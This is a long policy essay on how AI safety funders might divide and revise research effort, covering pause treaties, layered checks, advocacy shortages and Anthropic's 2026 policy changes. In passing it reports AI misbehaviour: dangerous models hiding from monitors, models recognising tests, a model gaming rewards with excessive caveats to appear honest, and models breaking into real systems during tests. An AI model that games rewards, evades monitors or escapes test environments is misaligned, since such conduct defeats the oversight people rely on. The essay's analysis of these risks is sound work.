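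The plan has four principles. Governments prevent an intelligence explosion, so progress continues at a more ordinary pace. Companies publish how they train models and what research they are doing, but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries are free to catch up, so no small group controls the most powerful systems. If the agreement breaks down, everyone should be in roughly the same position as before it began.

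The last principle deals with a danger in any long pause, which is that computing power would keep growing while governments held research back. If developers then resumed racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and progress would be faster than if nobody had paused. If the agreement collapses, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built after it was made.

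That can restore the old stock of computing power, but it can't make published research secret again. A commenter on *AI 2040* raises this problem and prefers plans that people can amend later. Another worries that new techniques could make models whose weights are already public too dangerous. Both are good objections. Total openness also conflicts with Christiano's wish for laboratories to protect research secrets. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the aim but doubts that governments could easily achieve it.

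Kokotajlo considers inspection feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the main obstacle is getting governments to agree. *Introducing Plan A (2026)* accepts that the scenario depends on America making good choices throughout, and treats it as a minimum standard for judging other proposals. People who expect slower progress object that the scenario offers little guidance on what to do if AI's self-improvement stalls. They also worry that strict control over AI would concentrate power in the governments that exercise it.

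A funder can support parts of the plan without expecting a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that engineers develop inspection devices, ways to restrict a data centre to running models rather than training them, and audits that protect private information. Governments could track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire more experts. He also suggests that companies might have to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and development. That would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which does almost the reverse by Gan's figures. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, so the plan could begin without China's agreement.

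### When every condition has to hold

Critics object that many safety plans are chains. The first step works only under one condition, the second requires another, and so on, so that one false assumption ruins the whole plan. They count at least eight such conditions in Google DeepMind's approach. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

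A plan that depends on eight conditions can therefore be likely to fail even if each condition looks likely to hold. For a 90% chance that all eight hold, each would need to be almost 99% likely.

In practice, though, many of the conditions depend on the same facts, so they are not independent. If alignment is tractable, for example, current training is more likely to work, audits are more likely to find faults, and AI systems are more likely to be trustworthy research assistants. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is tractable and a 20% chance that it is hard, and that each condition has a 98% chance of holding in the first case but only a 58% chance in the second. Each condition is still 90% likely overall, but the chance that all eight hold is now 68%.

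Other conditions conflict. Very fast progress makes it more likely that AI will be able to help with safety research, but less likely that anyone will have time to check that help. The chance that two conflicting conditions both hold is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if all eight always fail together.

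A plan can still succeed when one of its conditions fails. If the people carrying it out notice half of the failures in time and find another way to do the step, eight independent conditions at 90% each give about a 66% chance of success. The estimate also depends on how critics count the conditions. They can divide one assumption into several, and it is easy to forget that each part should then get a higher probability than the whole.

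The critics recommend pursuing several routes to success, each relying on a different condition. If three independent conditions each have a 60% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three has a 22% chance of working. With three measures that each need a different one of those conditions, the chance that at least one works is 94%. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* took this approach some years ago. It listed alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful but successful AI companies, and information security, and argued that progress on any of them would help.

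Shared causes make a chain of conditions more likely to hold, but they make backup measures much less reliable. Anthropic hopes that a dangerous model won't be able to get past half a dozen different checks. Suppose each check catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the checks are independent, all six miss it only about once in 16,000 cases. Now suppose that one in five dangerous models is good at hiding, and that each check catches 20% of those and 95% of the rest. Each check still catches 80% overall, but all six now miss about one dangerous model in 19.

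A low chance of success is not enough reason to reject a plan. The 2026 Plan A estimates about a 4% to 17% chance that it will be carried out and avoid catastrophe. A funder also needs to know how much its own contribution would raise that chance, and whether the work would still be useful if the full plan were never carried out.

### What experts say should come first

Surveys can show whether a wider group of specialists agrees with these plans. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research by importance and tractability. They favoured early warning and monitoring. The areas they rated most promising included tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as deception, hacking or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They also gave high ratings to better oversight of AI agents and research into how abilities emerge as models grow.

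This supports something close to line C, but a ranking doesn't show how to divide a budget. Suppose 100 experts rate the three lines in the running example. Sixty are certain that alignment is tractable, and the other 40 are certain that it is hard. Their average ratings will be 6.0 for A, 4.2 for B and 5.8 for C, the same as the expected values from before. B comes last, although 40 of the experts think it is much the best line and the square-root rule would give it a fifth of the budget. Ratings of importance and tractability also leave out how much others are already doing, which is what a small funder most needs to know.

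*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It comes from an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from leading AI companies, government institutes and universities in both the United States and China. A committee drafted the text and revised it after several rounds of comments.

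The committee didn't say how much effort each area should get, and it probably couldn't have with so many people to satisfy. The agreement between its priorities and the companies' plans isn't independent support for those plans, because the committee drew on earlier lists of priorities from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

The document is more useful on cooperation. It identifies research that rivals have reason to share, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing to sell aircraft. An accident at one company can damage the whole industry, and sharing this research gives competitors little advantage. Examples include some verification methods, risk management standards, and evaluations of dangerous abilities. These areas should appeal to a funder who is unsure whether governments will cooperate, since the research would be useful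 with or without a treaty.

### Where the people and money go

Large funders also spread their money widely, judging by their public calls for proposals. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited technical proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million. That summer the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with about £15 million for alignment research outside the institute. These calls show what funders were willing to consider, but the final division also depends on who applies and how good the proposals are.

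Counts of people are more informative about the field as a whole. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites a 2025 count by McAleese of about 500 people doing non-technical work on AI safety in roughly 45 organisations. The same count includes about 600 technical researchers. The field is therefore very small, and its people are split fairly evenly between technical and other work.

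The non-technical half is divided much less evenly between research and advocacy. A 2025 estimate put American AI governance at the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* recommends one advocate for each researcher, or even three. Reaching one would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and reaching three would mean moving about 138. The recommendation comes from the head of a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, who advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

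If research and advocacy were equally important and both followed the square-root rule, the next advocate would add about 1.9 times as much value as the next researcher. Advocacy may also have little effect until enough people do it. One study found that long doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes only slightly, and policymakers may need to hear the same message from several independent people before they act.

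Companies also don't put into practice everything that safety researchers have worked out. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. Anthropic could therefore close more than a third of the gap between its score and a perfect one by copying other companies, without any new research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, now thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misalignment. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will have the time or desire to carry out.

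(A perfect score would not mean that a superintelligence was safe. The measures that companies neglect could also be ones that matter little, although rating agencies presumably try to leave those out.)

### Do incentives, talent or disagreement explain the division?

Within technical research, the companies' plans broadly match the priorities of surveyed experts. Anthropic emphasises audits and monitoring, and Google DeepMind emphasises tests for dangerous abilities and better oversight. These methods also help a company release a product with fewer faults, so it is hard to tell whether the plans reflect commercial incentives or expert opinion.

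The survey and the Singapore Consensus covered only technical research, so the shortage of advocates can't count as a departure from the surveyed priorities. Someone who used these two sources to divide a whole philanthropic budget would leave out many of the options, including advocacy. The Singapore Consensus states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

Incentives probably explain much of this shortage. Research earns status and produces papers that others can judge, while successful advocacy is often private and hard to credit to anyone. Funders tend to reward new ideas and avoid paying two groups to do the same work. That makes sense for most research, but it may be a mistake in advocacy if people are persuaded by hearing the same message from independent voices. Research can also seem safer to fund because its most obvious failure is a wasted grant, whereas bad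 advocacy can make an issue partisan or lead to a poor law.

A general shortage of talent is a less convincing explanation. Applications to AI safety training programmes have multiplied, but there is no comparable route into lobbying and there are few jobs for people who want to carry out projects. The field seems to lack particular skills and places to use them. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that many of the people research organisations would hire next could do more good by founding or joining groups that build the field's capacity. Like other slow investments, such work suits funders who expect dangerous AI to arrive late.

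Disagreement also affects how effort is divided, and some of it is about how dangerous it would be not to regulate. People who think an AI takeover is about as likely as not can accept a serious risk of passing a flawed law. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks a takeover is much less likely and worries more about bad rules becoming permanent, so he wants much stronger evidence before governments intervene. Others expect political will to rise on its own once AI causes enough alarm, and would rather prepare inspection technology for when that happens. Advocates answer that a warning leads to action only if policymakers already understand what it means.

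Funders could ask researchers what they think the field needs most and compare the answers with the jobs those researchers hold. If most of them think advocacy is more valuable but still do research, incentives or a lack of suitable jobs must be holding them back. If most think research is more valuable, they disagree with advocates about what the field needs, and higher pay for advocates won't settle that. Funders should also ask people outside the field, since most researchers have already chosen research over advocacy.

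## When should the division of effort be revised?

Funders often reconsider a research line only when its grant runs out, whether or not they have learned anything in the meantime. It is better to state at the start what evidence would change the plan, because people can say more honestly what would count as failure before their jobs and reputations depend on the answer.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

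RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners take an existing plan and list what must be true for it to work. They focus on assumptions that could plausibly fail and would force a large change if they did. For each one, they name a signpost, an observable event that would be a reason to revise the plan. They also prepare shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails.

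Anthropic's plan to audit models repeatedly during training, for example, assumes that some known technique can catch a dangerously misaligned model. Improving the audits would be a shaping action, and paying a small team to work on new methods would be a hedge. A funder could list its own assumptions in the same way (the thresholds here are invented):

| Assumption | Signpost | Prepared response |
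|---|---|---|
| Audits find most hidden faults | Auditors find less than 73% of the faults that researchers plant | Move audit money to new methods |
| Companies will improve current training without outside money | Two leading companies cut their alignment teams by a third | Fund that work outside the companies |
| Developers act on bad test results | A developer releases a model that failed a test it had agreed to | Move money from tests to work on enforceable rules |

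A signpost has to be specific enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. "Alignment looks harder than we thought" is too vague.

### When a policy stops working

Researchers in the Netherlands developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for managing water. They ask under what conditions each policy would stop meeting its goal, and which other policies would still be available by then. Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. The barrier lasts 50 years if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and 100 years if it rises half as fast. Planners can agree on the 50-centimetre limit without agreeing on when the sea will reach it, but they have to allow for the time it takes to switch. If a new barrier takes 20 years to build, they should start when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres at the faster rate,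 or 40 centimetres at the slower one.

The same reasoning works for a safety portfolio. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is tractable, which makes line C (evaluation and monitoring) worth 5.5 points, and lines A (improving current training methods) and B (new methods) worth 5.0 each. Suppose also that C's figure assumes auditors find 80% of planted faults, and that C's value falls in proportion if they find fewer. C then stops being the best line when auditors find less than about 73%. The funder should name B rather than A as the replacement, since A will probably be worth less too if auditors are missing faults because models recognise tests.

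Suppose auditors look for 100 planted faults every quarter. If their true success rate is still 80%, the chance that they find fewer than 73 is only about 3%. If it has fallen to 65%, that chance is about 94%, so the signpost works well. With only 20 planted faults, the chance of a false alarm is about 20% each quarter, so at least one false alarm in a year is more likely than not.

The funder also needs time to move people. If the success rate is falling by 2 points a quarter and the move takes two quarters, it should begin below 77%. That early warning has about a 19% chance of being a false alarm each quarter, so it should lead only to cheap steps, such as finding supervisors for B. The funder can move the money once the rate is below 73%. (Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case both thresholds are too low.)

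### Trying new lines or backing proven ones

A funder can use signposts to decide when to leave a line of research, but must also decide how much to spend on trying new ones. Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler earns something from each play and also learns about that machine.

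In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found a way to solve one version exactly. The gambler gives each machine a score, the Gittins index, and always plays the machine with the highest. The index is the largest value, over all possible rules for when to stop playing, of:

E[discounted winnings until stopping] / E[discounted time until stopping]

Suppose a new research line has a 20% chance of producing 10 points every year and an 80% chance of producing nothing, and that one year's work will show which. Each year counts 90% as much as the one before. The best rule is to continue if the line works and stop if it doesn't. Under that rule, the expected discounted output is 0.2 × 10 × 10 = 20 points and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 years, so the index, which is the first divided by the second, is about 7.1. The funder should therefore try the new line before a proven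 one that produces 7 points a year, even though the new line's first year is worth only 2 points on average.

Several of the assumptions behind this result don't hold for research. If the funder has to work on the new line for three years before finding out whether it works, the index falls from 7.1 to about 4.8. Delays also undermine the method, because it assumes that nothing changes on a line while the funder works on another, but results from old experiments keep arriving.

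A deadline also makes new lines less attractive. With ten years left and no discounting, the new line is worth trying if the proven one produces less than about 7.1 points a year. That limit falls to about 4.3 with three years left and 2 with one year left. A funder should therefore try most of its new ideas early, and one that expects dangerous AI next year should mostly back what already works.

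The index also assumes that the research lines are independent, though results on one often change the outlook for another. For example, the earlier test of alignment difficulty, which was right 80% of the time, has an index of zero because it doesn't reduce risk by itself. It was still worth up to 23% of all effort because it helped the funder choose between A and B. Switching between research lines also takes time and effort, unlike switching between slot machines.

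A more basic problem is that bandit theory assumes a gambler who sees the winnings, while nobody sees how much a year of safety research has reduced the chance of catastrophe. A funder has to use substitutes, such as the number of planted faults found. Bandit theory is useful mainly as a reason to value new lines of research for what funders might learn from them, and to value them less as time runs out.

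### An AI system that budgets its own research

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to AI agents that do research. One agent writes plans and another carries them out by coding, running experiments and analysing the results. Both share a limited allowance of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so planning leaves fewer for experiments.

PrimeScientist keeps all its plans in a tree, in which each plan is a revision of an earlier one. At each branch, it picks an already tested option with a probability proportional to:

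(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 / (share of the allowance left), up to a maximum of 10

At the start, α is 1, so a branch with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.4. When a fifth of the allowance is left, α is 5 and the better branch is 32 times as likely to be chosen. The system also follows a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that drops a plan if it scores more than 0.05 below its parent branch's average.

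Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which keeps revising a single line of work. On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 10% higher and made about 13 attempts per task, compared with AutoResearch's 27. But each system had only one run per task, and excluding a single task reduces the lead to less than 4%. On six programming tasks that Yu and colleagues repeated three times with a smaller model, average scores were practically equal, but PrimeScientist needed about 24% fewer attempts. The evidence that PrimeScientist needs fewer attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better results.

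It is less clear that the improvement came from adjusting α. In another test with the smaller model, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537. Choosing at random averaged 0.502, always strongly favouring the best branch averaged 0.507, and a fixed setting in between averaged 0.452. The adaptive rule's lead of 0.03 over the next best rule could easily be luck, because each fixed rule had only two runs per task and it would be odd for a moderate setting to be worse than both extremes.

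The lesson for funders is that time spent choosing experiments can save more money than it costs when experiments are expensive. But these tasks all came with a score, which many safety problems lack.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The best-known triggers in AI safety were in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

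Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it relies on regular public risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

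Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Even an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

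When evidence is this ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic applied its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out the danger. It could apply them at a reasonable cost. Pausing whenever it can't rule out danger would cost much more, and the company might have to keep doing so for years.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, also argues that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. If he is right, a trigger that would harm an organization can bias the measurement used to decide whether it has been met.

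Critics are more concerned about trust. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The old policy did let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

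### Moving 150 engineers

Anthropic also reassigned staff in early April 2026, when it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, researchers moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

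Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the move on 31 August, a month after the company reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Most of the move was over before those incidents came to light, so that part could not have been a response to them. Anthropic says it made the move because its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, staff were using far more autonomous agents, and new infrastructure was growing faster than its defences.

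The company thus changed course because of a forecast, without waiting for an accident or a fixed threshold. But the effort did not cover the place where the accidents happened, an outside organisation's test environment where the models were running and internet access had mistakenly been left open. Anthropic had been relying largely on that environment as a single layer of protection. After the incidents, it paused outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, and restarted most of them once it had built better monitoring.

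Anthropic can reverse smaller decisions much faster. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, for instance by adding excessive caveats to appear honest. The decision sacrificed little, didn't depend on rivals, and required no agreement about how dangerous the model was.

### What prevents revision

Someone who has worked on a research line for years is often the best judge of whether it has failed, and also has the most to lose by saying so. A funder can reduce this conflict of interest by asking an outsider to judge whether the signpost has been reached and by promising staff a year's salary if the line closes. Temporary moves, like those of Anthropic's engineers, are probably easier to accept because nobody has to give up a career.

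People also stay with a line of research because they have already spent so much on it. If a project has used four years of funding and needs one more, the funder should compare what a fifth year of funding would achieve there with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The first four years matter only for what they produced, such as skilled staff or a nearly finished result.

A subtler failure is to ignore ambiguous results that together justify a change. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is tractable, and then sees seven independent results, each 1.1 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is tractable. No single result would lower the probability enough to justify switching from A, but together they lower it to about 43%, where B is best. A funder who dismisses each result as too weak to matter will never switch, so it should update its estimate after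 each one.

Warnings inside a company can fail in the same way. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, so it kept using those environments longer than it should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Finally, people can rewrite a trigger when it is about to take effect. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a more demanding one, for a model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one.

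Anthropic then revised the remaining threshold twice. In April, it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't count unless AI capabilities also advanced twice as fast. In July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Both changes ruled out interpretations under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner.

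Each change is defensible. The threshold is meant to detect AI speeding up its own progress, and a constant rate of progress is some evidence that this isn't happening. But a company can usually find a defensible reason for a change that suits it, and an outsider who sees only the reasons can't tell whether the company would have made an equally sensible change in the other direction.

### When the trigger itself is wrong

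Karnofsky replies that a fixed trigger can be a mistake, and that following a mistaken one can make people less safe. He thinks the old policy may have led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its models and neglect many small, dull security improvements that would have helped against more threats. Anthropic's leaders also saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements for those thresholds by then without something like a pause, which could last years. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable.

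Some evidence supports that preference. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, a goal that proved achievable. Under the new policy, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards against such misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the system in October. But Anthropic chose that goal and graded its own result, and meeting the goal didn't require a pause.

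The right amount of discretion depends on how reliable the trigger is and how much one trusts the people who would otherwise decide. Suppose a pause gains 5 points when the trigger is right and loses 2 when it is wrong. If the trigger is right 70% of the time, always obeying it gains 2.9 points on average. A company with discretion might avoid every mistaken pause but also find reasons to skip some necessary ones. Discretion is then better only if the company would carry out more than about 83% of the necessary pauses. If the trigger is right only 40% of the time, that threshold falls to 40%.

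Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for thresholds that people wrote years in advance with little idea of what they would mean, and weaker for a company with a strong commercial reason to continue. Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive, mainly because they think the roadmap and risk reports help make up for the lost commitment. They also already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather the company be open about that than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

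One compromise is to let a company change its triggers only after a notice period. Anthropic can currently publish a change on the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice, it could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't rewrite a threshold in the week a model crossed it. Karnofsky had pushed for the February change for about a year, so a notice period wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

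In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down without a binding trigger. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when investors had reason to want the model sooner. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

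Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a company can use its discretion to be more cautious, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy might have required. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the decision to the company's own judgement. If Anthropic published exit criteria for the delay, like those it set for its engineers in April, outsiders could check whether it had met them before training began.
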